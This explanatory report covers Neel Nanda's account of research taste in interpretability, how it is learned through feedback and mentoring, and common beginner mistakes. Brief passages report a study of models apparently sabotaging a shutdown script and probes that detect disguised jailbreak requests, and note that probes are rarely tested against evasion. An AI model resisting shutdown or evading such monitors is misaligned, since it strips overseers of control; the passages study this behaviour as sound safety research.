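# Neel Nanda on Research Taste: What It Is and How It Is Learned

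## What does Nanda mean by research taste?

Research taste is the judgment a researcher uses to make decisions that have no obviously right answer, such as which problem to take on, which odd result to pursue, and when to give up on an idea. In a spring 2025 post, *My Research Process: Understanding and Cultivating Research Taste*, Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote that talent matters but people mostly learn taste, and that with the right mindset they can learn it faster. He was disagreeing with a common view among researchers that taste is a gift.

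Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how an AI model works by examining its weights (the numbers set in training) and its activations (the numbers it computes from a particular input). The field was tiny when Nanda entered it. According to AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, he did several research internships after graduating from Cambridge, then joined the AI company Anthropic, where he worked with the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. In July 2025, aged 26 and with no degree beyond his first, he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had come to run the DeepMind team "by accident". He had joined as an individual researcher, and the lead stepped down a few months later.

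Nanda does most of his mentoring through MATS, a programme in which junior researchers ("scholars") do AI safety research under an experienced mentor. By his own count in the summer of 2025, he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers. He bases his account of taste on that experience and on introspection.

The post is the third of four in Nanda's sequence *How I Think About My Research Process*. Nanda (2025) opened the sequence on 26 April with a post that divides a project into stages, and a day later came *My Research Process: Key Mindsets* (2025), on truth-seeking, prioritisation and moving fast. The post on taste appeared between then and 12 May. It ends with the promise of a fourth post, on choosing a research problem, but fourth place went to *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), which bears the date 12 May. Nanda's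 advice on finding ideas came out in a long guide for new researchers that he last updated on 2 September 2025. It is blunt: having good ideas takes forever to learn, so beginners should "cheat" and pick a well-scoped project, such as an extension of an existing paper. (Nanda credits Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro as co-author of the post on taste, which is a reason not to lean too hard on any single phrase in it.)

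### A broad definition and a narrow one

Nanda uses "research taste" to mean the intuitions and good judgment that guide a researcher's ambiguous or open-ended decisions throughout a project. It includes gut feeling, explicit reasoning from concepts, and the ability to come up with new ideas. It probably excludes questions with a quick and plain answer, such as whether a program runs. In his call for MATS applicants that summer, he added that these skills take a long time to gain but very little time to use. An experienced researcher may see in a minute that an experiment would be inconclusive, while a beginner may find out only after two weeks of coding.

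Olah had used the phrase more narrowly. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah (2021) described taste as, roughly, the ability to choose good problems to work on, though he labelled the piece a rough note that he might not stand by on further thought. LessWrong's entry on the term, *Research Taste* by Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson, similarly defines it as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. The phrase is older than both pieces. *Two rules for good research taste* takes it from Olah's essay but also finds it in a 2009 note by Dah Ming Chiu.

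The difference matters to a beginner whose mentor supplies the problem. Under Olah's definition, the beginner has little occasion to use taste until the next project, but under Nanda's, they use it as soon as a plot looks strange and they have to decide whether to investigate. Nanda agrees that problem choice is the most visible part of taste, but he told 80,000 Hours that people mistake it for the whole.

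Nanda's and Olah's views are closer than their definitions suggest. Olah says that nobody has taste in isolation, and he warns against searching for the perfect problem before doing hands-on work. So even a researcher who wants taste only for choosing problems has to acquire much of what Nanda includes in the term.

### What taste does at each stage

Nanda divides a project into four stages, which are choosing a problem, exploration, understanding and distillation. He gave 80,000 Hours the example of investigating why a certain AI model acts as if to preserve itself, for instance by resisting shutdown. That example can illustrate all four stages, though some of the decisions below are invented to fill it out.

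Choosing the problem requires judging how interesting and how tractable it is. Is the behaviour important enough to study, and can two people make progress on it in a few months? The safe alternative might be to extend someone else's published result. Nanda describes what good judgment feels like at the three later stages, but not at this one.

Exploration starts when the researcher has a problem and no hypothesis. In interpretability this stage often takes up more than half of a project, and many people do not realise that it is a stage. The aim is to gain information. Nanda prefers methods that give a researcher many things to look at, such as reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers), over methods that return a single accuracy figure. If the model seems to misread which of its instructions takes priority in several of these texts, the researcher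 has to decide whether that is a clue or noise. Nanda's own guide is his gut reaction, which may be excitement, boredom or a flinch from something messy and ugly. He is excited by unexpected structure and by anything that suggests further experiments or touches an old curiosity.

Understanding begins once there is a hypothesis to test, in this case that the model is confused. The researcher then chooses an experiment that would distinguish confusion from a real tendency to avoid shutdown. Nanda suggests changing the part of the prompt that might be causing the confusion. If the behaviour disappears when the instructions are clear, that strongly supports the confusion hypothesis, while continued resistance casts serious doubt on it.

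This stage feels less pleasant to him. He has a beautiful hypothesis that he wants to believe, but it feels unstable. He looks for the flaw that might explain this, works out what he would see if it were real, and designs an experiment to test for it. A good design feels clean and he would trust its results, but with a bad one his unease keeps shifting and he can keep thinking of other explanations.

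In distillation, the researcher compresses the findings into a few claims with evidence and communicates them. The hard part is deciding what to leave out. If a team tried six methods and one of them, a change to the prompt, was enough to make the argument, the paper should be about that change, no matter how long the other five took. Nanda feels impatient with length and needless detail until he can cut nothing more without losing something important. If he cuts too much, he senses a missed opportunity because the story has lost an exciting thread. The story also has to be true, and he wants any key limitation stated in the abstract because many readers read no further.

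These descriptions report one researcher's feelings, and a novice can be just as excited by a worthless result. Nanda recognizes this in the opening post of the sequence, where he writes that exploration should feel like play in the long run but tells beginners not to worry about that yet, because it takes well-calibrated intuitions. The descriptions are better read as what a researcher might eventually experience than as instructions for the first month.

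### Four ingredients

Nanda also divides taste into components. One is intuition, the fast sense that a direction is promising or that an explanation is too simple. He labels it "System 1", the psychologists' term for quick, automatic thinking, and compares its growth to the training of a neural network. Most people mean intuition when they talk about taste. He reports that his own intuitive recommendations have a decent hit rate, though he gives no figure.

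The conceptual framework is the slow, deliberate ("System 2") counterpart to intuition. It is knowledge of a field deep enough to reason with. In interpretability, this includes how transformers work (the design behind most language models), findings such as superposition (models seem to pack more concepts into their activations than they have dimensions to hold them), and the standard techniques, with a sense of what each can and cannot reveal. The framework lets a researcher explain a gut feeling or overrule it. Nanda thinks this matters especially in interpretability because the field still has no settled method that one could memorise and apply. He is less sure about other fields.

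Research taste also includes a strategic picture, which covers which problems matter, what people have already tried, and what would count as new. Nanda starts his own by asking which work will lead to better outcomes from AGI, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. He thinks curiosity-driven fields have a strategic picture too, since some advances open the way to many others and some lead nowhere. He wants researchers to dwell on the big picture until the important things start to excite them, rather than override their curiosity out of duty. Olah shares this ideal and advises researchers not to force themselves to work on something dull, because people are much less effective that way.

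The last ingredient is conviction, a belief in one's direction that is strong enough to survive setbacks.

An invented case shows how the four bear on a single decision. A researcher wants to know where a language model stores a fact while processing text. She gives it the text "Anna lives in Paris. At home she speaks" and then the same text with Rome in place of Paris. Using a technique called activation patching, she copies the model's activations at one position from the Rome run into the Paris run and checks whether the answer switches from French to Italian. It switches when she copies the activations at the city's name, as she expected. It also switches when she copies the activations at the full stop.

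Her first reaction is intuitive. The result interests her because a full stop ought to be the dullest place in the sentence, though someone else might have found punctuation boring and moved on. Next she draws on her conceptual framework. In this kind of model, each position can draw on the positions before it, so the full stop could well hold a summary of the sentence, which makes the result believable. But she also knows of a duller explanation. Models read text in chunks called tokens, and if "Paris" and "Rome" break into different numbers of tokens, the position she took for the full stop in one run may hold part of the city's name in the other. She spends ten minutes printing out the tokens and finds that they line up.

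Whether to spend more than an afternoon on the result is a strategic question. If others have already shown that models store summaries at punctuation marks, she has done little more than replicate their work. If not, the finding could show people who want to monitor a model where to read its activations. She finds related work but nothing on this kind of fact, and gives herself a week to pursue the result.

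On the second day the effect vanishes for half of her new prompts. Without conviction she would probably stop there, but conviction alone would lead her to explain the failures away. She goes through them instead and notices that the first sentence in each contains a comma. The model may be storing its summary at the comma, a new prediction that she can test the same morning.

Nanda says that a strong framework sharpens intuition, experience builds both, and strategic awareness directs conviction toward something productive. In the invented case, the next time the scholar notices a punctuation mark behaving oddly, her gut reaction will include some of what she had to work out slowly this time.

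### Strategic conviction

Nanda thinks conviction can both help and mislead a researcher. It helps because exploration is messy and produces many negative results, so a researcher who drops every idea at its first failure never gives any of them a fair trial. Feeling that an idea is exciting and important also helps a researcher stay motivated and focused. But people generally develop conviction long before they develop correct intuitions, a pattern he often sees in those he mentors. A researcher's confidence is therefore poor evidence of whether an idea is good.

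His answer is what he calls strategic conviction. The researcher adopts a confident frame of mind to keep up momentum, but regularly steps back, looks at the direction sceptically and is prepared to abandon it. This lets her work confidently without having to believe that the direction is right. The scholar in the example acts during the week as though the full stop matters, then spends time on Friday asking whether it does.

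How often to step back depends on the scale of the decision. For exploration, Nanda suggested to 80,000 Hours that people pick a very small hypothesis, test it and step back within about a week, asking every day or two whether they have learned anything. For whole research directions, Olah, who worries about the same kind of attachment, proposes that researchers set aside a week or two every one to two years to list the most promising alternatives and ask which they would choose if they were starting from scratch.

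Someone who has spent five days acting as though an idea is right may not judge it fairly on the sixth. Nanda's advice to write down predictions beforehand helps a little, because it gives the researcher a record of what success was supposed to look like.

There is also a case for being more stubborn than Nanda seems to recommend. The AI researcher Christian Szegedy, whose comment Olah reproduces, said that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began as ideas that everybody called useless or uninteresting. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, because people seldom hear from researchers whose stubbornness led nowhere. Strategic conviction would let Szegedy ignore his mentors but not his results.

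Nanda claims that taste is largely learned, but he also says that conviction, one of its four ingredients, is in his experience more a matter of personality and preference. If so, conviction is hardly learned, and his claim applies to the other three ingredients and the habit of stepping back.

### One skill or several?

Research taste covers both choosing a problem and cutting an abstract, so the term may be little more than another name for being good at research. Nanda's own usage supports this suspicion. He lists debugging code among the short-range forms of taste, although he says that taste by definition concerns things that are not immediately obvious. With 80,000 Hours he named prioritisation and scepticism as key skills alongside taste, but in the post he treats knowing when to leave a thread and spotting a flaw in an experiment as parts of taste. In his call for MATS applicants,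 he wrote of harder-to-learn conceptual skills that people "collectively" call research taste.

He uses one name because he thinks making good judgments is a fairly general skill, and that getting better at one facet of taste often helps with all of them, for example through better concepts and more knowledge of the field. This is plausible. Someone who has designed patching experiments for months knows what they cannot show, and will recognise that a project proposal is hopeless if it relies on them to show it.

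But in that example it is knowledge of interpretability that carries over, and Nanda notes that taste often translates poorly from other fields. A truly general skill of judgment should transfer better. Taste seems general across the stages of a project within one field, but much less so across fields.

Nanda offers no measurements for the claim that the facets improve together, and they would be hard to obtain because even a single facet is hard to measure. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton built a 2026 benchmark of how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research, using experienced people's judgments as the standard. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored proposals written by an AI model. When they compared proposals answering the same question, one researcher's initial preferences matched those of others 53% of the time, barely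 above chance. After the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement was 68% for judgments they held with strong confidence.

Judging written proposals is only a small part of what Nanda means by taste. If experienced people's judgments of proposals are this noisy, a study that compared people's skill at choosing projects with their skill at designing experiments could easily miss a real connection between the two.

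For now, "research taste" is best used as a collective name for judgments that draw on the same knowledge, so a researcher may be good at judging experiments but bad at choosing which projects to start. Nanda expects this pattern in beginners, because they can learn within days whether an experiment was well designed but may wait months to learn whether the project was worth doing.

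## How does feedback build taste, and can it be sped up?

Nanda explains the slow growth of taste by comparing a researcher's intuition to a neural network in training. A new network starts with more or less random weights, so its first outputs are useless. A training program feeds it an example, compares its output with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, then repeats this many times. In the analogy, the weights are the researcher's intuitions, each decision in a project is an example, and the decision's outcome is the right answer. A novice's intuitions start out poor, like a new network's weights, so Nanda thinks it is normal to begin without taste and counterproductive to try to force it.

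Taste is best learned from plentiful, varied, high-quality examples, but in research they are few and arrive late. A network may train on millions of examples, while someone who finishes a project every three months finds out only four times a year whether a project was a good choice. Olah had already pointed out in *Research Taste Exercises* that a real test of an idea often takes months. Research also seems to give worse feedback than programming or startups do, according to *A model of research skill*, an essay based on interviews with Nanda and other researchers. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that there is not really a science of whether a research question will work out, so researchers have to rely on intuition, though evidence and argument can inform it.

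A person can learn from far fewer examples than a network because she can ask why an answer was right and apply the reason to new cases. But a network always produces an output before the program compares it with the answer, whereas a person can run an experiment without predicting the result, then feel that she expected it all along. Much of Nanda's advice has researchers make a prediction before they see the result.

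### Fast skills first

In his guide for new researchers, Nanda sorts research skills by how long a learner waits for feedback.

| Time to feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; deciding whether to continue or change direction; recognising a bad idea without trying it first |
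| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

His time estimates are rough and vary between sources. In the post on taste, he gives hours to days for designing an experiment, but he told 80,000 Hours days to weeks. For a major strategic direction, his estimate in the post extends to years.

Some slow skills are also part of fast ones. A typing error crashes a program at once, but a subtle bug can go unnoticed for weeks if the plot still looks reasonable. Interpreting a result takes minutes, but Nanda classes it as a slow skill to spot an "interpretability illusion", a result that seems to support a claim about the model's workings but does not. A skill is fast or slow depending on how soon the researcher learns that she was wrong, which may be long after the computer has finished.

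Nanda concludes that beginners should set taste aside at first. "It's a massive pain," he told 80,000 Hours, and it becomes much easier to learn once the other skills are in place. The guide allows at most a month for the basics, then two to four weeks for throwaway projects of one to five days each. The quality of the ideas behind these projects hardly matters. He thinks people without a mentor have even more reason to wait, because taste is much faster to learn with one.

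This advice works if a beginner postpones only the strategic part of taste, having good ideas, which Nanda calls the core of taste in the guide. She can't postpone all of taste as he broadly defines it, because designing any experiment already requires some. Learning the faster skills first also shortens the slow feedback loops, though Nanda does not spell out this argument. Someone who can test an idea in two days instead of ten gets feedback on five times as many ideas in the same time.

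### Learning more from each result

One of Nanda's two remedies is to become more sample efficient, which means learning more from each experience. Before an experiment, the researcher writes down what she expects and why she thinks it is the right experiment to run. For a whole idea, Nanda suggests she ask how surprised she would be if a month of work turned up nothing interesting. She keeps a research log as she works, and when a result arrives, she compares it with her prediction and asks whether luck, execution or judgment explains the difference.

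Only the last of these bears directly on taste. Suppose a researcher predicts that she can tell from a model's activations whether it can answer a question, and her test finds nothing. If she later discovers that a bug scrambled her data, her idea is still untested. Suppose instead that the test succeeds, but only because the questions the model couldn't answer were all longer. Then her judgment failed, because she could have thought of length beforehand. If she logged only "failed" in the first case and "worked" in the second, she would wrongly think less of her idea after the first and trust her judgment more after the second.

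Nanda recommends that researchers spend at least an hour on a post-mortem after every mini-project. That is a lot for a one-day project, but the project is meant to teach them something. They ask what they tried, what worked, what mistakes they made, what they would do differently, and how to apply the answers to their future work. He also recommends a weekly review, with questions such as what took the most time and what they are confused about.

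A researcher can learn only so much from one result. If her only project on small models failed, she may decide that small models are a waste of time. This resembles overfitting in machine learning, where a network trained too much on a few examples memorises their quirks and does badly on new ones. Nanda asks learners to look for general themes, and a log makes that safer because a learner can check whether the same error appears in several projects before she draws a rule from it.

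### Getting more results

The other remedy is to find more data, and Nanda thinks a mentor is perhaps the biggest accelerator. He calls a mentor's judgments supervised data and contrasts them with the slow reinforcement learning of doing research oneself. In supervised learning, every training example comes labeled with the correct answer. In reinforcement learning, the learner takes a series of actions and has to work out which ones earned a reward that often comes only at the end.

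A research project resembles the second arrangement. Over four months a scholar makes hundreds of decisions, and then the paper turns out well or badly. Clumsy experiments can hide a good choice of problem, and a lucky result can make a poor choice look wise. A mentor can judge a single decision on the day the scholar makes it and explain why it was good or bad.

Nanda's exercises get more out of these labels. Before a meeting, the scholar lists her questions for her mentor, such as whether to run experiment A or B, and writes down the answers and reasoning she expects. If his answer differs from her prediction, she tries to find out what he knew or noticed that she did not. When he makes a suggestion or asks a question she had not expected, she asks what led him to it.

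She also repeats the mentor's reasoning back to him in her own words and asks what she has missed. Nanda calls this one of his most effective tactics for learning from people. It can reveal that she got the right answer for the wrong reason, which prediction alone would miss. Suppose she and the mentor both choose experiment A, but she chooses it because it seems more conclusive and he chooses it because it takes an hour. Next week the quick experiment may not be the conclusive one, and their agreement on A won't have taught her which to run.

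Papers are a larger source of feedback and take up only the reader's time. Nanda calls them offline data, the machine-learning term for records of what others did. The reader stops after the introduction, predicts the methods and main results, and then reads on. Where the authors chose differently, she asks why. She can check several predictions in an afternoon, while her own project might take months to test one.

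But journals and conferences mostly publish projects that worked, so guessing what papers found gives a reader little practice at recognising projects that fail. Nanda also estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because the researchers were not sceptical enough, and he often sees newcomers assume that every choice in a paper had a principled reason. A reader who treats all those choices as correct will learn from bad examples. He therefore wants her to look for flaws as well, and ideally to run the doubtful experiments herself.

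Peers help even if their taste is no better than the learner's. Explaining a plan to them exposes its weak assumptions, and the learner also hears how they reason about their own plans.

Finally, she can choose projects that give partial results early over ambitious ones that take a year to show whether they worked. Mechanistic interpretability suits this well, since a researcher can often try an idea on a small model or a little data first. Nanda suggests asking how she could find out as fast as possible that a direction is doomed.

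### What is a mentor's verdict worth?

The exercise that most directly trains the choice of problems is in Olah's *Research Taste Exercises*. Researchers list ideas, have a mentor they respect rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the disagreements. Nanda credits Olah as an inspiration for his own exercises, which include a slightly stricter version of this one. The learner spends at least an hour writing 20 or more ideas in a blank document. She then rates them privately before seeing the mentor's scores, so that each rating is a prediction, and asks about every large gap.

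Olah concedes that such feedback is generally worse than trying the idea, but it takes so little effort that a researcher can get orders of magnitude more of it. The rough calculation below uses numbers invented for this report to illustrate when the extra quantity makes up for the lower quality.

Information theory measures feedback in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Suppose half of a researcher's ideas are good and she finishes four projects a year. Even if each project shows for certain whether its idea was good, she gets at most 4 bits of yes-or-no feedback a year on her choice of projects.

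Now suppose that a mentor calls each idea good or bad and is right 70% of the time. After hearing his verdict, she still has a 30% chance of being misled. Her remaining uncertainty is

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits,

so the verdict has given her 1 − 0.88, or about 0.12 bits. Twenty rated ideas give her about 2.4 bits, which is less than her four projects. A hundred give her about 12 bits, three times as much. If the mentor spends two minutes on each idea, the hundred verdicts cost him under three and a half hours.

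The number of mentor verdicts needed to match the four projects depends heavily on how often the mentor is right. It takes 15 if he is right 80% of the time, but 138 if he is right 60% of the time. The calculation leaves out that a project teaches much more than whether its idea was good, and that a mentor can explain his scores.

A more serious problem is that the calculation treats the mentor's errors as independent, when real mentors make the same mistakes repeatedly. If he underrates every project that involves building a dataset, collecting more of his ratings will not average out that error. A learner who imitates him perfectly will acquire this blind spot along with the rest of his taste.

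Several of Olah's other suggestions in *Research Taste Exercises* use evidence from outside the mentor's circle. One is for a researcher to watch what happens when other people try an idea she also had, and compare the result with what she expected. Someone who brainstorms a lot will have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one she tries, so other groups will test some of them. Seeing someone else publish her idea can hurt, but she gets feedback without doing the work herself, and it does not depend on a mentor's opinion. Olah also recommends interviewing researchers about how they pick problems, and reading the history of science to see why some people pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored. Other exercises are to make the strongest case for a neighbouring school with different taste, and to ask where one's own community has been wrong in the last few years.

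Nanda's exercises focus on mentors and papers. This makes sense for a beginner, who is probably wrong more often than her mentor and can't yet tell where he is biased. As she improves, his systematic errors make up a growing share of what she still has to learn, and Olah's outward-looking exercises become more useful.

### What can a mentor do in 90 minutes a week?

Nanda spends little time with his MATS scholars. He told 80,000 Hours that he takes on eight roughly every six months, puts them into pairs and meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, with all four meetings in one evening. He admitted that he is not very good at getting people to move on, and in practice had about 16 scholars. According to MATS's *Summer 2026* page, participants should expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, so his format is not unusual for the programme.

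Over the 12 weeks of the main research phase, a pair of scholars gets 18 hours with Nanda. MATS requires each scholar to work 40 hours a week, so the two work 960 hours between them, and their time with him equals less than 2% of that.

Nanda's limited time with the scholars can still matter, because taste is quick to use once someone has it. Most of the hours in a project go into code, where the scholars get quick feedback without him. He often does not read their code, and told 80,000 Hours that he just hopes it is not full of bugs. He uses the meetings for the decisions that steer the rest of the work. If he persuades a pair to drop a hopeless direction two weeks before they would have dropped it themselves, he saves them 160 hours of work, almost nine times what he spends with them in the whole phase.

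Nanda considers pushing scholars to change direction one of the most valuable things he does for them. He also suggests problems, which lets newcomers bypass the skill that is slowest to learn, and helps them choose between experiments. He points them to earlier work so that they don't repeat it, looks for flaws they are too close to see, and tells them about skills they hadn't recognized as skills. Some people benefit just from having to present their work every week. When he began supervising, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly check-in made.

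The format suits scholars who can work fairly independently, and Nanda tries to select for that. Past scholars have told him that he expects independence and can be blunt. A beginner who gets stuck on code for days would probably need more than a weekly meeting.

Scholars can also borrow a mentor's taste without improving their own. A pair could follow Nanda's advice for 12 weeks, publish a good paper and be no better at choosing their next problem. Nanda says he aims both to lend scholars his taste and to help them develop their own, and the second aim depends largely on what they do with his answers. A scholar who writes down her prediction before hearing his answer can learn from comparing the two, rather than just following his advice. She doesn't always have to follow it, either. Nanda notes that she knows far more about her specific problem than the mentor does, and that this can be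 enough for her to make a better decision than even a very senior researcher.

Between meetings, or without a mentor, the learner has to supply her own feedback. Once she is past the throwaway projects, Nanda recommends that she work in sprints of one to two weeks. After each sprint, she spends an hour or two on a post-mortem, then switches to another project unless the current one seems truly promising. A year of two-week sprints gives her 26 such decisions, compared with four for someone who finishes a project each quarter.

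Stopping after two weeks gives weaker feedback than finishing a project. A researcher can see by then that a direction is stuck, but may not be able to tell whether it needs six weeks or will never work, and won't find out after dropping it. Nanda accepts this drawback for beginners because what they learn matters more than what they produce, but he warns them against switching so often that they never learn how to get unstuck.

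## Which mistakes does he see in his mentees and in his own work?

Most of the mistakes Nanda describes in his post on taste involve beginners trusting their own ideas and published papers too readily. His more practical warnings come from his guide for new researchers, his post on research mindsets and his 80,000 Hours interview. By a "mistake" he means something he often sees people do and thinks is bad for them, though he allows in the guide that it may work well for others. He gives no counts, so his texts don't show which mistakes are most common.

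### Trusting ideas and papers too much

Nanda writes in the post on taste that he often mentors people who start out far too attached to flawed ideas and engage poorly with criticism. They are more confident than their judgment warrants, and because good taste often comes with confidence, they can easily mistake their confidence for taste.

His remedy is mostly to let it happen. The beginner writes down why the idea is good, pursues it and sees how it fails. He says in the guide that it is often useful to chase, once or twice, an idea that seems certain to be epic and discover that it isn't. This does the least harm during the throwaway projects, when a wrong idea takes up a few days. He even sees an advantage in early overconfidence, since it leads people to do more research and so learn more.

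In the guide, Nanda argues that excitement about a result should make a researcher more suspicious, because most true results are dull while a fair number of false ones are exciting. For example, suppose that half of 100 early results are true, and that 5 of the 50 true ones and 15 of the 50 false ones look exciting. Only 5 of the 20 exciting results are then true, so an exciting result has a 25% chance of being true, compared with 50% for the results overall. This is in tension with Nanda's use of excitement as a guide during exploration, but the two are compatible if researchers use excitement only to choose what to look at next, and not to judge what is true.

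Nanda says that even great papers contain a lot of "janky crap", and that a well-known co-author doesn't guarantee quality. Newcomers understandably trust published papers, because researchers rarely mention in them which choices they made out of haste or habit. Nanda suggests that readers look for flaws, but also study the experiments they admire and work out what made them effective.

### Misjudging the stage

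Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people in the exploration stage often feel they are failing because they have no hypothesis, no clear plan and no story about why the project will matter. They get stuck or stressed, although nobody should expect to have these things at this stage. Nanda, a former pure mathematician, admits in the mindsets post that he has struggled to act before he knows the right next step.

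He attributes feeling stuck largely to a lack of skill, and his guide suggests ways to get unstuck. A researcher can read examples from her dataset, change the prompt, or try any quick technique that gives her something new to look at. She can also set a five-minute timer and list things she is curious about, or possible explanations for whatever confuses her.

Other people leave exploration too early. They find one anomaly and commit to studying it in depth before they know enough about the problem to judge whether it is worth studying. Nanda advises them to keep exploring even when they have a plausible hypothesis, and to assume that the true explanation is probably something they haven't thought of yet.

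He has rules of thumb for noticing a rabbit hole. In a throwaway project, two hours without learning anything is enough reason to try another approach, and after two or three dead ends it is fine to pick another problem. In a larger project, the researcher should stop every hour or two to ask whether she is making progress. After five hours without learning anything, she should probably change her approach, and after two days she should seriously consider a different project.

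These rules are based on learning rather than success, so an experiment that rules out an explanation resets the clock. They work less well when a researcher has to build something first. Someone who spends two days getting a large model to run has learned nothing about it, but that is a poor reason to drop the project. Nanda recommends starting with a small model, which reduces the problem.

The opposite mistake is switching between ideas too often. People who do this never learn how to get unstuck, and they end up with many superficial findings, none of them interesting. Nanda writes in the mindsets post that readers probably know which way they err and should ignore the advice meant for people who err the other way. But he told 80,000 Hours that people are typically biased towards thinking they need more of what they already do too much. If so, the two-day rule will appeal most to readers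 who change projects every week. A research log would help them see how often they have switched and what they had learned before each switch.

### Evidence that proves too little

Many researchers try to show that a technique works by reporting decent results, but Nanda wants to know whether it beats a baseline, the simple or standard method people would otherwise use. For example, a researcher who wants others to use a steering vector (a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations) has to show that it works better than simply instructing the model to behave differently. The comparison also has to be fair, and it is easy to spend a week tuning one's own method and only ten minutes tuning the baseline.

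People also strain to find positive results because they think only those are worth sharing. Nanda prefers a well-analysed negative result to a poorly supported positive one, and says he has had only positive feedback for publishing negative results. A student whose department counts publications may not have the same experience. Nanda concedes in the guide that academic pressure to publish discourages people from admitting limitations.

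Too little scepticism is hard to notice because, as he puts it in the mindsets post, it just feels like doing research. He therefore recommends that researchers list ways their hypothesis could be false before testing it, or imagine an obnoxious sceptic and ask what would leave that sceptic with nothing to say. He also recommends recording which claims they made before seeing the data, and including randomly chosen examples in the write-up so readers can check for cherry-picking.

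Another mistake is running too many experiments. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people try too hard to be comprehensive when they should look for the "killer experiment" that would settle the question. Further experiments can come afterwards. Even ten experiments won't help a researcher choose between two explanations if the results all fit both equally well.

His team's study of apparent self-preservation shows how simple a decisive experiment can be. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown script. Partway through a series of maths problems, the models were told that the computer would shut down before they finished. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, a member of his team, read the reasoning that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote during this test. The model seemed to treat finishing the problems as its main task and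 the shutdown as an obstacle. When they changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

That result suggested the model was confused. It did not rule out a weak drive for self-preservation that a clear instruction can override, and it is little evidence about other models in other situations. Still, in a separate 80,000 Hours interview about interpretability, Nanda described the model as "just really confused". He notes in the guide that the project began with simple methods that ignore the model's internals, and never needed anything more complex.

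The second example concerns RMU, a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to build biological weapons. RMU retrains the model so that dangerous text produces activations close to a fixed target, while ordinary text produces much the same activations as before. In simplified form, training minimises

‖h(d) − c·u‖² + α‖h(o) − h₀(o)‖².

Here h(d) and h(o) are the retrained model's activations on dangerous and ordinary text, and h₀(o) are the original model's activations on ordinary text. The target has direction u and size c, and α is the weight given to the ordinary text.

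Nanda says the original paper presented u as a meaningful direction, and follow-up work found that a random direction performed just as well. The target was simply so large that it broke the model's processing. RMU now picks u at random.

Nanda uses the case to argue for ablations, in which a researcher removes or replaces one part of a method at a time to see whether the method still works. Better benchmark scores could not have revealed this error, because the method worked and only the explanation was wrong. But people who believed the explanation could have wasted months looking for more meaningful directions.

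### Reading too long and writing too late

Some beginners, especially those with an academic background, spend months reading papers before they write any code. They want to understand the field before they contribute to it. Nanda thinks this is a mistake, because people learn which gaps in their knowledge matter by working on a project, which also gives them a reason to fill those gaps. He thinks they should mix reading with coding from the start, skim most papers and study a few closely.

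They can also read too little. Nanda says that people in interpretability commonly repeat existing work, and that they have less excuse now that language models can search the literature. A search before a project takes about an hour.

Other beginners delay because they are looking for the best first project. Nanda says they won't find it, since they can't yet tell good projects from bad ones, and better ideas come from doing the work. He suggests extending a paper instead, for example by testing whether a published probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept from a model's activations, still works on a newer model. He warns against growing attached to this first project, which was "probably badly chosen".

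People also leave the writing until the end of a project because experiments are more fun. This hurts the research as well as the paper. Nanda observes that researchers often understand what a project was about only when they write it up, which is also when they notice the experiments they forgot to run. If that happens two days before a deadline, it is too late to run them.

The writing is often unclear, too. After weeks or months on a problem, a researcher finds everything about it obvious and overestimates how much a reader will follow. She can't see the gaps herself, so Nanda advises her to show a draft to people who know enough to engage with it and are willing to criticize it. When something she thought was clear confuses them, she should find out why and fix it. He also recommends asking for comments on a bullet-point outline, before she writes prose she might have to throw away.

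### Nanda's own fads

Nanda applies some of this criticism to himself. His guide lists several "fads", lines of research that were popular for about a year, made some progress, then ran into limits and lost their appeal. Newcomers who learn the field from older papers often don't realise that it has moved on.

One fad is the study of toy models, tiny networks trained on a simple, artificial task. Nanda made his name partly with such work. He told 80,000 Hours that he studied the weights of a model trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock face) and found an unexpectedly beautiful algorithm based on Fourier transforms. He no longer recommends this kind of project. He argues that the field already knows toy models are sometimes interpretable, and he doubts that more specific lessons will carry over to real language models because the two are so different.

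He also counts incremental work on sparse autoencoders as a fad, including papers he was involved in. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many components, in the hope that each has a readable meaning. His team spent most of 2024 on them, but he said he had not learned much in the first half of that year in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team had been trying to improve a score for how well the tool could reconstruct the model's activity in interpretable pieces, and they could raise it without knowing whether the tool was useful.

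Later in the year the team asked what they could do with sparse autoencoders and compared them with simpler techniques. The autoencoders were quite good for finding new hypotheses when the team did not know what was going on in a model, but probes and steering vectors did better when they already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. One of these studies tested whether such tools could recognise harmful requests that users had disguised to get past a model's safeguards. A probe did so about 99.9% of the time, though Nanda told 80,000 Hours not to be too impressed, because hardly anyone had yet tried to fool such probes.

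This is much the same error as reporting decent results without a baseline, and an experienced team made it for about six months. In his guide, Nanda still recommends sparse autoencoders for exploring something mysterious, but he no longer accepts "what if we used sparse autoencoders for this?" as reason enough for a project.

When he entered the field, he hoped that researchers might reverse engineer models and understand everything important that happens inside them. He now considers this "basically doomed". In his reading of the research, models have some understandable structure that drives their important actions, plus a very long tail of minor rules of thumb. Researchers can often ignore the tail in practice, but not if they want to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, because the deception could be in the part they haven't explained.

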